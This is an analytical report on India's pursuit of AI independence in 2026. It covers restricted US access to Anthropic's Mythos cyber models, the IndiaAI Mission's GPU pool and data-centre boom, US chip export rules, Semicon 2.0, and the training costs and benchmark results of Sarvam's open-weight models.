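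The results of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber-defence programme, supported Krishnan's view. In its first two months, roughly 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic chose partners whose software many others rely on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A large Indian bank or public digital service could plausibly meet that test.

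On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this kind within six to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Indian defenders therefore had perhaps until December, or June 2027 at best, to find and fix the worst flaws in their systems before criminals could easily obtain such tools.

### India's place in Project Glasswing

On 2 June, before the order, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that fewer than ten were Indian, some public and some private, and that nobody had disclosed their names. They were to receive Mythos Preview, the earlier model. Each organisation still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, so some may not have started using it before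 the cut-off.

The order covered Mythos 5 but not Mythos Preview, so the Indian members may have kept access to the older model throughout June. Lakshmi T wrote in August that a handful of Indian organisations had access to it, and that talks were under way to include security and AI teams at some of the country's largest companies.

The ministry was asking for more than this. On 3 July Krishnan said India was still negotiating with the Americans over access to Glasswing, which suggests that the few Indian members did not include the teams he wanted to equip. He described India as "one of the trusted countries" exploring participation. In his letter a week earlier, Lutnick had cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), all of them American.

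The US had withdrawn its export controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but India was still excluded because Anthropic was coordinating any wider release with the US government. Anthropic had a strong reason to wait for agreement while Lutnick could restore the controls. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) wrongly attributes India's exclusion to Washington keeping its restrictions on Mythos 5 after lifting those on Fable 5.

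For India the result was much the same as a ban, and in one respect harder to deal with, because neither side published the terms of access. A company can apply for an export licence under published rules, but Krishnan described access to Mythos as a formal process still under negotiation. The Trump administration had not explained how it chose even the American organisations, according to *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026).

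India's position had changed by December. On 3 November IT ministry sources said CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, had gained access to Mythos, although they did not say which version. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that the agency would begin with limited data in an isolated environment. The sources said they would "slowly route anything we want to test" because "the cure should not be worse than the problem".

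That caution is reasonable. To find flaws in the software behind a power grid, Mythos has to read the code, and its answers are in effect a list of ways to attack the grid. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, as it does with Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. CERT-In would presumably not want a foreign company to hold such a list. Anthropic was developing an alternative that stores prompts and responses on the customer's systems. This would help with secrecy, but Anthropic could still withdraw the model.

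Even so, the delay set CERT-In back. It got access five months after Anthropic's warning, about a month before the earliest date the company expected rivals to catch up, and then planned to go slowly.

By late November, other Indian organisations might also be able to get access, as Anthropic was letting security teams apply for Mythos 5.2, its newest version, through a verification programme. This was more open than an invitation, but Anthropic still decided who passed. CERT-In's access had not brought India any closer to domestic control, since Anthropic still held the weights and the US could presumably restrict the model again.

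### Testing code without Mythos

In July CERT-In was already running what Krishnan called a "dry run". It had set up a sandbox, an isolated computer system also described as a "war room", where staff used other AI models to find vulnerabilities in code and work out how to fix them safely. IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reports that the exercise was meant to prepare staff and systems for Mythos and to repair flaws in the meantime.

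Reports differ on what the ministry's best-known figure measures. Gupta quotes Krishnan as telling an industry conference that the models in use were "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos". Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026), an IANS report of the same event, says he told the conference that existing models could carry out 60–70% of the testing exercise. Ten days later, IANS went back to describing the figure as a share of Mythos's capabilities. None of these reports mentions a benchmark or method, so the figure is best read as an official's rough impression.

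Suppose Mythos would find 100 serious flaws in a payments system. If "60–70% as capable" means that the other models would find that share of the flaws, they would miss 30 to 40, and CERT-In wouldn't know where those were. If it means that the models can do 60–70% of the planned tests, CERT-In would at least know which tests it still had to run. In both cases, the missed flaws would probably include the hardest to find, and an attacker may need only one.

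Any single percentage would also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's November results include a test called CVE Rediscovery, which presumably measures how well a model finds flaws that people have already catalogued. Opus 5.5, a new, cheaper model for general use, scored 81.3% with its safeguards removed, while Mythos 5.1, a recent restricted model, scored 78.3%. Mythos 5.2, a restricted model that was already available, scored 89.6%.

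The ministry did not name the models in its sandbox, which matters more for domestic control than the percentage does. Gupta describes the work as an independent capability. That would be true if CERT-In had downloaded the models to its own machines, but not if it used American models over the internet.

Practising with a weaker model was worthwhile in any case. Anthropic said the main difficulty in cybersecurity had become checking, reporting and fixing the many flaws AI finds. An agency that learns to confirm a flaw, alert the right department and install a fix without breaking a public service can use those skills with any model. If it had waited for Mythos to build this process, it might have had thousands of findings in November and nobody ready to act on them.

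Repairs need staff and money. Krishnan said the ministry was encouraging government departments to set aside at least 15% of their IT budgets for cybersecurity. The advice covered cybersecurity in general, so a department could follow it without buying any AI. That may be sensible where old systems need replacing more urgently than scanning. But 15% of a tiny IT budget does little for a small department with very old software.

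### The demand for published access tiers

Some Indian experts wanted to replace these private negotiations with public rules. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India "should not settle for discretionary access". He wanted the US to treat India as an ally, or at least set up a transparent framework for trusted partners based on Pax Silica and similar agreements.

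Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of AI&Beyond, proposed tiers of eligibility modelled on the Quad (India, the United States, Japan and Australia) or on "NATO+", an informal name for NATO and a few close US partners. Bindra warned that if the US decided each case separately, it could use access to AI as a bargaining tool. For example, an American negotiator might withhold approval for an Indian agency until Delhi gave way on a tariff.

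Under published tiers, an Indian hospital network could find out, before spending money on a system, which models it was eligible for and what security checks it had to pass. It could also challenge a refusal by citing the rule, which it could not do in July because there was no published rule.

However, India might not like its tier. The Biden administration's diffusion framework for chips also had published tiers, and it put India in the second. One sign that India might again fall outside the closest group of partners came in September, when Anthropic's head of public-sector work, Teresa Carlson, said the company's goal was to make all its tools available to the US government and "our five eye community", according to FedScoop (2026). The Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group consists of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and does not include India. Carlson was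 describing a sales effort for government customers, not US policy.

Washington would also learn little about a particular user from its country's tier. US officials had objected to a South Korean Mythos partner over its supposed links to China, so they would probably want to keep vetting individual organisations whatever tier India received. A workable system would therefore need published criteria for organisations, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal, as well as a ranking of countries.

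Tiers would make access more predictable from month to month, but India would still need a fallback because even clear rules can change, as the end of the diffusion framework showed.

### The turn to Chinese open-weight models

Some Indian companies looked for a fallback that needed no approval from Washington. Gupta reported in July that companies were increasingly evaluating open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and Qwen, from Alibaba. He did not name the companies or say how many had moved real work to these models, so his report is evidence of interest but not yet of a large shift.

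Bindra said a company could run the models on machines in India at much lower cost, stop paying for each API request and fully fine-tune them (train them further on its own data). As with any downloaded model, the company would keep its copy but have no right to the next version.

Whether a company saves money by running a mid-sized open-weight model itself depends on how much it uses the model. At the IndiaAI Mission's March price, a machine with eight H100 GPUs costs ₹29,376 a day, or about $316. That would buy roughly 6.3 million output tokens from Fable 5 at its launch price. A company that generates more than that each day could save money by running its own model, if the quality is good enough. DeepSeek's hosted V4 Pro costs far less than Fable 5, so a company would need to generate about 91 million tokens a day to match its price. These estimates leave out engineers' pay and the charge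 for input tokens, and a company that does not qualify for the Mission's prices would pay more for its GPUs.

Bindra also saw a political risk because the US "may still interpret widespread adoption as a geopolitical signal". India had joined a US-led group that wanted AI supply chains free of China, and was asking the US for access to a restricted cyber model. Given how US officials reacted to the South Korean partner, an Indian IT company with Chinese models throughout its systems might find it harder to join a list of trusted Mythos users. No Indian company is known to have lost access for this reason, but one that hopes to use Mythos would be wise to ask before switching to Chinese models.

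Gupta also reports that experts think companies that change models are unlikely to return quickly, even if they regain access to Mythos 5, because they would have to repeat their performance tests, retrain the system and obtain regulatory certification again. American AI companies could therefore lose Indian customers for much longer than the cut-off itself, which lasted less than three weeks. This gives them a commercial reason to press Washington for the predictable access that Krishnan had requested.

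## Chips and data centres: what India controls, July to November 2026

A company that downloads an open-weight model still needs GPUs to run it. India had tens of thousands of GPUs by the second half of 2026, and Indian companies were planning to buy far more. Indian companies owned most of the GPUs in the government's public pool. But American companies had designed the chips, which remained subject to US export rules after they reached India.

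### The public pool

The IndiaAI Mission's pool had more than 38,000 GPUs in June, and that is still the best official figure. The press later reported a total of 45,000, but ministers' answers to Parliament in July and August do not appear to confirm it.

Ministers reported that by 22 July the Mission had 15 approved suppliers and had approved 93.18 lakh (9.318 million) GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). A junior minister gave the same three numbers on 6 August, so either officials had approved nothing new in those two weeks or the figures had not been updated.

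Some of the suppliers belong to India's biggest business groups. Jio Platforms is part of Reliance, Tata Communications is part of the Tata Group, and Yotta is part of the property group Hiranandani. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports 14 suppliers, ten from the first round of bidding and four from the second. The figure of 15 given to Parliament may include a company from a later round.

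The article also lists Google among the American makers of the pool's chips, but Nvidia made most of them. The first-round suppliers agreed to provide 18,693 GPUs, including 12,896 Nvidia H100s and 1,480 H200s, a later model. Those two types alone made up 77% of the GPUs. The figures count what companies promised to buy and supply, so some GPUs in the official count may not have been running yet.

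The government has also ordered its own AI system. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* describes it as a system of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 billion billion calculations per second) for a data centre in Shastri Park, Delhi. The National Informatics Centre, the government's IT agency, runs the site.

The figure depends on the precision of each calculation, which was apparently missing from the minister's answer. At the 16-bit precision common in AI training, one H100 performs about a thousandth of an exaflop, so matching the new system would take roughly 1,100 H100s, equal to about 3% of the public pool.

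The new machine is hard to compare with India's scientific supercomputers for the same reason. The National Supercomputing Mission had 40 supercomputers in September, with a combined 68 petaflops (0.068 exaflops), according to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). The new system appears 16 times as powerful as all 40 together, but the real gap is probably smaller because scientific machines usually report their speed on 64-bit calculations, which are much slower.

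Government ownership of the Delhi machine will matter more than its size. If a foreign supplier withdrew a model that a ministry relied on, the government could give that ministry computing time at once, without asking a private company to move its paying customers. The ministry would still need a suitable model, and the machine would still run on imported chips unless its supplier had found an unusual alternative.

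### How much of the pool India uses

If all 38,000 GPUs ran for a full day, they would supply 912,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, the 9.318 million GPU-hours the government had approved by July would last about ten days.

The calculation leaves a lot out, so a programme more than two years old may not have done as badly as the result suggests. Suppliers added their GPUs gradually, so far fewer were available in 2025. They also rent GPUs to private customers, whose hours would not appear in a count of subsidised projects. However, teams may not use all the hours they get, which would make the true result worse.

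The official count also seems to leave out most of the computing time for India's large models. Takshashila reported earlier in the year that the Mission had awarded more than ₹1,100 crore in compute subsidies, over 85% of it for generative models. At ₹153 an hour for an H100, that would pay for about 72 million GPU-hours if the government covered the whole bill, and more if it covered only part. Ministers reported about an eighth of that to Parliament. If the 237 projects exclude those awards, the approved total is around three months of the full pool's computing time instead of ten days.

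The average project on the official list received about 39,300 GPU-hours, enough to run eight GPUs for nearly seven months. That is plenty to adapt an existing model to Indian contracts or medical notes, but far too little to train a large model from scratch.

Even with the missing hours added, demand was weak. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard in October. The government was therefore likely to encourage suppliers to sell computing time to customers anywhere in the world, at commercial prices above the Mission's rates. The suppliers had asked for this so they could stay profitable until Indian demand grew.

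Two weeks later, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian AI builders had funding but were struggling to secure chips, memory and power. Both accounts can be true, because the Mission's rules exclude some startups and larger requests take weeks to approve. A founder may therefore be unable to find GPUs while some in the public scheme sit idle. Some builders may also need newer chips than the H100s that make up much of the pool.

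Memory supply is a separate problem. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers place in stacks beside the processor, and almost all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. If those three companies cannot make enough, Indian buyers have to wait, even if they have the money and no export restriction applies.

The government has responded by changing how it buys computing time. In the earlier rounds, a supplier with no approved users earned nothing from the Mission. In the latest round, which covers 10,000 more GPUs, the government will buy five years of computing time in advance and hand it out as people apply.

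That comes to 438 million GPU-hours. At the earlier average price of about ₹115 an hour, they would cost roughly ₹5,040 crore ($540 million), more than the ₹4,563 crore budgeted for the compute part of the Mission. Users would pay some of this back, and the new bids may produce different prices. But if demand stays weak, the government will now pay for the idle machines.

This could still help domestic control. A government that already owns computing time could reserve some of it for hospitals or tax offices that suddenly lose access to a foreign model. GPUs a supplier has rented to a company in Europe for two years would be much harder to get back, unless the contract lets India reclaim them in an emergency. Officials have not said that either arrangement includes such a reserve.

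### The private building boom

Private companies plan to build on a much larger scale. Rhodium Group counted more than $300 billion in commitments to Indian AI data centres over the year to October. It expects the country's data-centre capacity to at least triple within three years and cites more optimistic forecasts of sixfold growth.

Low costs explain part of the boom. Rhodium ranks Mumbai as the world's second-cheapest major data-centre hub to build in, after Shanghai. India also added a record 50 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2025, when average wholesale electricity prices fell by 16%. Foreign cloud companies also benefit from the tax holiday, and state governments offer cheap land and power.

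Indian companies have made the largest pledges. Project InnerSpace, an American non-profit that promotes geothermal energy, lists $110 billion from Reliance and $100 billion from the Adani Group, against $35 billion from Amazon, $17 billion from Microsoft and $15 billion from Google. The two Indian groups account for about three-quarters of the total. Companies often spread such sums over many years or never spend them in full. Some of the Indian groups also have partners, according to DW, so an Indian company may not control everything inside its data centres.

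Chip orders are better evidence than pledges that computing capacity will be built. In August, AM Intelligence, whose parent group also owns the renewable energy company Greenko, placed a binding order for 9,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin AI systems. Business Standard's *Data centre firm AM Intelligence orders 9,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin systems* (2026) describes the order as part of an $8 billion plan for one gigawatt of computing capacity.

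Two days later, Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026) reported that the Indian company Yotta would order 50,000 Vera Rubin GPUs and another 45,000 GB300s, the latest that Nvidia was then selling. If all 95,000 arrive, Yotta will own two and a half times as many GPUs as the whole public pool had in June, and its GPUs will be far more powerful.

It is unclear who in India would use them, since both Rhodium and the official who spoke to Business Standard described low demand. Rhodium concludes that Indian data centres will mainly serve foreign customers, especially since US demand for AI exceeds US capacity.

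Rhodium expects this to pull India towards the United States, whatever Delhi says about non-alignment. It argues that a country cannot be neutral if it hosts foreign computers, uses foreign models and sells AI services to foreign companies. That goes too far, since India could do all of this with customers and suppliers from several blocs. But if most of the customers are American, the Indian companies that serve them will lobby hard against anything that might upset Washington.

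The arrangement also gives India something to bargain with. American AI companies that come to depend on Mumbai for capacity would have a reason to oppose a US order that provoked India. This is close to what Krishnan meant by "Mutually Assured Disruption". But the leverage will only work if the capacity is hard to replace, and American companies can also build in other countries.

### Power and local opposition

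India's cheap solar power will not be enough to run these data centres. In the second quarter of 2026, the country wasted more than 8,100 gigawatt-hours of solar generation, or 11% of the total, because the grid could not carry it. That averages about 3.7 gigawatts over the quarter, almost enough for four data centres the size of the one AM Intelligence is planning. But the surplus comes during the day, often far from where it is needed, and data centres also run at night. Operators will have to pay for batteries, long transmission lines or other sources of power.

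Industrial customers also pay far more than the wholesale price for electricity. Rhodium blames surcharges that subsidise other users, transmission fees and waste in distribution. A typical project needs 30 to 40 separate approvals, and buying land is difficult across much of the country. NITI Aayog's proposed single approvals system would help with the paperwork but would not add transmission capacity.

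Demand on the grid will keep growing. S&P Global expected India to overtake Japan and Australia to become the second-largest market for data-centre electricity in Asia-Pacific. Water may also be a problem, since many data centres use it for cooling and some Indian cities that want them are already short of it.

Rhodium sees the greatest political risk in the states. State governments gave developers cheap land and power in return for jobs, but a finished data centre employs few people. If it mostly serves customers abroad, residents may reasonably ask why they should share their water and electricity. Rhodium expects pressure on states to revise their terms, and thinks the central government's tax holiday is at less risk.

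This is a prediction, and some states may decide that the investment and prestige outweigh the drawbacks. But a backlash would hurt Indian operators as well as American companies, because both need the same land and power connections. A state that withdrew its discounts would also raise the cost of the fallback capacity that India might need in a cut-off. Requiring companies to keep more data in India would increase local demand, though Rhodium warns that it could cause friction with the United States.

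### Why an Indian location does not guarantee Indian control

CEEW, a Delhi energy and environment think tank, expects hyperscalers' facilities and colocation sites to dominate India's data centre sector over the next decade. Hyperscalers are giant cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In a colocation site, one company provides the building, power and cooling, and its tenants install their own servers.

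An Indian company may therefore own a data centre but have no right to use the GPUs inside it. The important questions for an Indian customer are who owns the machines and who manages the accounts.

| Arrangement | Owner of the GPUs | Who could lock out an Indian customer |
|---|---|---|
| An American cloud company in its own Indian building | The American company | The American company |
| An American cloud company renting space from an Indian landlord | The American company | The American company, or the landlord by cutting off power |
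| An Indian company renting out its own GPUs | The Indian company | The Indian company |
| An Indian company reselling Amazon's service | Amazon | Amazon or the reseller |
| A government data centre | The Indian government | The department that runs it |

Suppose a bank in Pune runs an open-weight model on GPUs that it rents from an American cloud company in Mumbai. If the US government ordered the company to stop serving Indian banks, engineers at its US head office could suspend the bank's account within minutes. The GPUs would still be running in Mumbai, but the bank could not log in. It would also lose access to its adapted model unless it had a copy elsewhere.

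The bank could ask an Indian court to restore the service. The cloud company would then have to choose between breaking an Indian order and risking criminal penalties in the United States, and Anthropic's response in June suggests it would break the Indian order. The Indian government might seize the machines as a last resort. But it would not have the passwords or the software that runs them, so its engineers would probably have to wipe the machines and set them up again, and the seizure would scare foreign investors.

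Ownership also affects privacy. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, US authorities with a valid legal order can demand data that an American provider controls, even if the provider stores it abroad, for example in Mumbai.

No US order has cut off ordinary Indian customers from rented computing power in this way. The June order covered two models, and Indian users could still rent American cloud servers throughout. A bank that wants to guard against a wider order would be safer renting from an Indian company that owns its GPUs, as most of the Mission's suppliers do, though even those suppliers have to follow some American rules.

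### What US rules allow India to buy

As of late November 2026, most Indian companies could probably buy advanced Nvidia chips without a US licence. The rule of 19 November formally abolished the Biden administration's diffusion framework and, according to Morrison Foerster, restored older licence requirements for three groups of countries. India does not appear to be in any of these groups, and it is not one of the five countries the rule added.

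Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China are an exception. They need a licence to buy these chips wherever they operate, so the Indian subsidiary of a Chinese phone maker would need one for an office in Noida. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that this requirement, which dates from 2023, was still in force.

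The November rule is another problem for Indian operators that want foreign customers. Rhodium expected Chinese AI developers, who are short of chips, to be keen to rent India's spare capacity, but an operator now needs a licence to supply them with more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s.

If an operator links two data centres so that they share work and copy data as one system, the US government counts their combined capacity towards the limit. An Indian company that rented Chinese customers 400 H100s in Mumbai and another 400 in a linked data centre near Delhi would therefore need a licence. The rule also covers operators that bought chips for Indian users and later switched them to Chinese users. Operators that already had large Chinese customers have until about 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

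The rule exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. The US government will consider other applications case by case, so the rule is not quite a ban. But it takes away some of the customers that might have used India's idle GPUs, just as Delhi was preparing to let suppliers look for business abroad.

The rule also gives the Indian government a reason to police Indian companies, because one careless operator could make chips harder for every Indian buyer to obtain. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might restrict imports from them, require new chip licences or lower their status under US export controls.

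Within days, firms that sell Nvidia's chips were warning specialised GPU cloud companies not to rent capacity to Chinese customers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* (2026). Nvidia then said it would make certain overseas cloud providers verify where their chips were, as IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported on 1 December. It is unclear whether those providers include any Indian companies. An operator that refused the checks might struggle to buy more chips, though the checks would not let Nvidia switch off a chip.

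President Trump made a much broader threat the day after the rule took effect. "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries," he said, and promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that built them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that he gave no details and had not briefed his officials. Taken literally, the threat would end American companies' part in India's data-centre boom. It contradicts his government's rule, which allows data centres abroad and exempts American companies from the new country licences if they report what they ship. Indian operators should probably plan around the published rule while remembering how little warning Anthropic's customers had in June.

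Yotta and AM Intelligence are especially exposed to a change in US policy because Nvidia was not yet selling Vera Rubin when they announced their plans. The US government could introduce a new licence requirement between order and delivery, which could be months apart. An Indian company that needs fallback capacity soon would run less risk by renting H100s that are already in the country.

### Semicon 2.0 and the Indian GPU

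In the long term, India plans to make more of its own chips. Semicon 2.0, the chip programme the Cabinet approved on 15 July, has an outlay of about ₹1.27 lakh crore ($13.7 billion), 12 times that of the IndiaAI Mission. The government said the programme would support economic growth, make supply chains more resilient and establish "technological leadership in critical industries", according to Business Today.

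The Finance Minister had said in February's Budget speech that the plan would support equipment and materials for chip factories, chip designs owned by Indian companies, and centres for research and training. These are sensible investments for a country building an industry from a low base, but little of the money is likely to lead to an AI chip soon.

By August, the 12 manufacturing projects approved in the first phase had a total investment of ₹1.64 lakh crore ($17.6 billion), and three had begun commercial production. Most of those three are probably packaging plants, as are nine of the 12 projects overall. Packaging plants create jobs and skills, but they depend on chips that another manufacturer has made.

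The main exception is the factory that Tata Electronics is building in Dholera, Gujarat, with technology from the Taiwanese company Powerchip. The partners planned it for chips of the 28-nanometre generation and older. A smaller number generally means that more transistors fit into the same area and use less power, though it no longer measures any particular part of the chip. The industry began making 28-nanometre chips in large numbers around 2011. Nvidia's H100, which is no longer new, is made on a 4-nanometre process by the Taiwanese company TSMC.

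A factory like Tata's could physically make a GPU, since Nvidia sold 28-nanometre GPUs in 2012. But a data centre would need many of these older chips, and much more electricity, to do the work of one modern chip. It would also need high-bandwidth memory and the specialised packaging that joins the memory to the processor. The Dholera plant is better suited to chips for cars, appliances, displays and power supplies. India imports those too, so the plant could reduce its dependence on foreign chips outside AI.

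India had no GPU of its own in November 2026. In early 2025 Vaishnaw said the country could develop one in three to five years, or between 2028 and 2030. A working design by 2030 is plausible, since many engineers in India already design chips for foreign companies. Developers would then have to move their code away from Nvidia's tools, and the first version would probably be slower than Nvidia's current chips. Few AI companies would choose it before the early 2030s unless the government paid them to or they could not buy anything else.

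Making an advanced GPU in India would take longer. India first approved large chip subsidies in December 2021 but didn't approve the Tata factory until February 2024. A leading-edge factory can cost more than $20 billion, which is more than the entire Semicon 2.0 budget, although private investors would pay part of the cost. India would also need a partner with the technology, and outside China only TSMC, Samsung and Intel are close to the frontier. Even if one of them agreed in 2027, India would be unlikely to produce leading AI chips before the mid-2030s.

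An Indian GPU would therefore almost certainly come from a foreign factory at first, most likely TSMC's. Even if India owned the whole design, the finished chips could still need US permission to leave Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government can control certain chips made abroad with American technology, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule kept this power worldwide for advanced computing chips. Factories must also presume that some advanced chips are AI processors under US control unless they can show otherwise. The new rule gives some designers fewer ways to show this, depending on where they or their parent companies are.

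## Indian models and the effort to fund and favour them, July to December 2026

India will not have its own AI chips for years, but Indian companies already train their own models. In the second half of 2026 the government funded more of these models and considered using them in some of its most sensitive departments, which made their quality much more important.

### The 20 projects

By July the IndiaAI Mission had chosen 20 proposals for support, 12 for large models and eight for small language models. The small models have fewer parameters, cost less to run and often specialise in one field, such as healthcare. In July the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the 12 large language models, according to *IndiaAI Mission*. In August the government called them large multimodal models, which can also handle images or sound. That can't be true of all 12, because Sarvam's two read and write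 only text.

Twelve developers are building the 20 models. Business Standard calls the developers startups, although Tech Mahindra is one of India's biggest IT services companies and BharatGen is a publicly funded project led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. The table lists the developers that ministers and the newspaper have named.

| Developer | Models | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
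| Sarvam | Text models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters | Released |
| BharatGen | Multilingual models | Several released |
| Avataar AI | A video generator, apparently the one called Varya | Released |
| Soket | EKA-1, a general-purpose model | Released |
| ZenteiQ | Dhir 2B and Dhir 5B | Released |
| Gnani | A speech-to-speech model | In development |
| Gan AI, Fractal, Tech Mahindra, Shodh AI | Large and small language models | In development |

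An official expected the remaining developers to release their models over the next 12 to 15 months. If the slowest take until February 2028, departments will have about a year to test those models before the five-year Mission ends.

Few people seem to get the finished models from the government. By 1 December, Sarvam's 30-billion-parameter model had 221 downloads on AIKosh, the Mission's online library of models and data. Developers more often use the American site Hugging Face, where one compressed version of Sarvam's larger model had 1,399 downloads in a month. These counts are a poor measure of total use, since one copy can serve thousands of employees and many customers use Sarvam's API instead. AIKosh would become more useful if Hugging Face had to block Indian users, because they could still download the weights from a server in India.

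### How Sarvam built its models

Both Sarvam models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which most of the parameters are divided into groups called experts. Each expert layer has 128 experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The 105-billion-parameter model uses eight, plus one that is always on, so only 10.3 billion parameters are active for each token, according to Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b-fp8*. The smaller model uses six experts and about 2.4 billion parameters per token. The models therefore need little computation for their size, but all their parameters must still fit in memory.

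Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes how the company trained the two models. Sarvam first trained the 105B model on 12 trillion tokens and the 30B model on 16 trillion, using code, web pages, mathematics, specialist texts and multilingual material, with synthetic text in every category. It then trained both on difficult prompts with answers it had produced and filtered itself. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, in which the models attempted problems in mathematics, coding and web search, and the training software rewarded good answers.

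Sarvam did all of this in India on the Mission's GPUs, but it used two techniques that the Chinese company DeepSeek invented and published. The larger model uses multi-head latent attention, which stores earlier text in a compressed form, and both models were trained with a version of a method called GRPO. This dependence is fairly harmless, since no government can withdraw a paper that Indian engineers have already read. Dependence on NVIDIA is more serious because Sarvam would find it harder to replace the help of NVIDIA's engineers, who worked with it to make the models run faster.

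Sarvam released both models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them, even if Sarvam later goes bankrupt or a foreign company buys it.

Sarvam advertises strong results in 22 Indian languages, but it concentrated its training on the ten most widely spoken, and its current developer guide, *Sarvam-105B*, lists only those ten and English. The company designed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, for all 22. That lowers the cost of processing a language such as Santali but doesn't train the model to use it well.

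BharatGen's models are harder to assess because Vaishnaw gave Parliament no figures for their parameters, training data or test results. He gave the sizes of Sarvam's models but described BharatGen's only as multilingual. The missing figures matter because a ministry that doesn't want to depend on one private company might prefer BharatGen, which is a public project.

### What the training cost

Sarvam published enough numbers for a rough estimate of the computing work, using a standard formula:

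training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, with about two used to make a prediction and about four to adjust the model based on the error.

For the larger model, 6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion gives about 7.4 × 10²³ operations. For the smaller one, 6 × 2.4 billion × 16 trillion gives about 2.3 × 10²³. An H100 can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in a large training run it might average 40% of that, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour. At that rate, the larger model would have needed about 515,000 GPU-hours and the smaller one about 160,000.

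The total is 675,000 GPU-hours, or four weeks on 1,000 H100s. At the Mission's March price of ₹153 an hour, that would cost ₹10.3 crore ($1.1 million). If the GPUs ran at 20% of their theoretical speed, which is possible with a mixture-of-experts model, the time and cost would double.

Sarvam's estimated computing use equals 7% of the 9.318 million GPU-hours that ministers reported allocating to 237 projects, and less than 1% of the roughly 72 million that the Mission's ₹1,100 crore in compute subsidies could buy. The estimate leaves out failed runs, experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which can easily use more computing than the main run. But even ten times the estimate would be less than a tenth of what those subsidies could buy.

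The cost of GPUs therefore can't be the main reason India has so few models of this kind. A better explanation is a shortage of people who know how to train them, which Suri described before the cut-off.

Accounts differ on how much the government paid. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar said in November that the Mission gave about 20 startups a 40% discount and sent the subsidy to the companies that owned the GPUs (Kanchwala, *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*). An earlier Outlook Business article quoted an unnamed source as saying that the government covered the whole bill for large general-purpose models. If Kumar's figure is right, the state's share of the two main training runs would be only about ₹4 crore.

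Kanchwala reported on 31 July, in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*, that Sarvam's next model would have more than a trillion parameters and be built from scratch in India. If it has 50 billion active parameters and learns from 30 trillion tokens, the main training run would take about 6.25 million H100-hours and cost around ₹96 crore ($10.3 million). Sarvam could pay for this from its $300 million funding round, even if experiments multiplied the bill several times. The model's size would affect customers more. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes, so a hospital would need something like a machine with eight H100s to run its own copy.

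### How the models perform

In Sarvam's own tests, the larger model performed about as well as other open-weight models of similar size. It scored 71.7 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, compared with 72.3 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 59.5 for the Chinese GLM-4.5-Air. It did best of the four models compared on long customer-service tasks. It did worse at repairing faults in real software, solving 45% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, while GLM-4.5-Air solved 57.6%. The announcement gives two different scores for the smaller model on a mathematics exam, 88.3 in the text and 80.0 in the results table.

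Outside testing produced much less favourable results. *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gave the larger model 18 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which averages results from several benchmarks, compared with 23 for GLM-4.5-Air and 33 for GPT-OSS-120B. On a hard test of using a computer's command line, the larger Sarvam model completed 1.5% of the tasks and GLM-4.5-Air completed 20.5%. Both Sarvam models also tended to guess when they lacked the relevant fact, which gave them heavily negative scores on a test that penalises wrong answers.

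The two sets of results probably differ because of the choice of tests. Many of Sarvam's were exams and puzzles, on which good models now score close together. Artificial Analysis included more long tasks, on which scores differ more. It did confirm one of Sarvam's claims, placing the larger model ahead of GLM-4.5-Air on its combined score for tasks that use tools.

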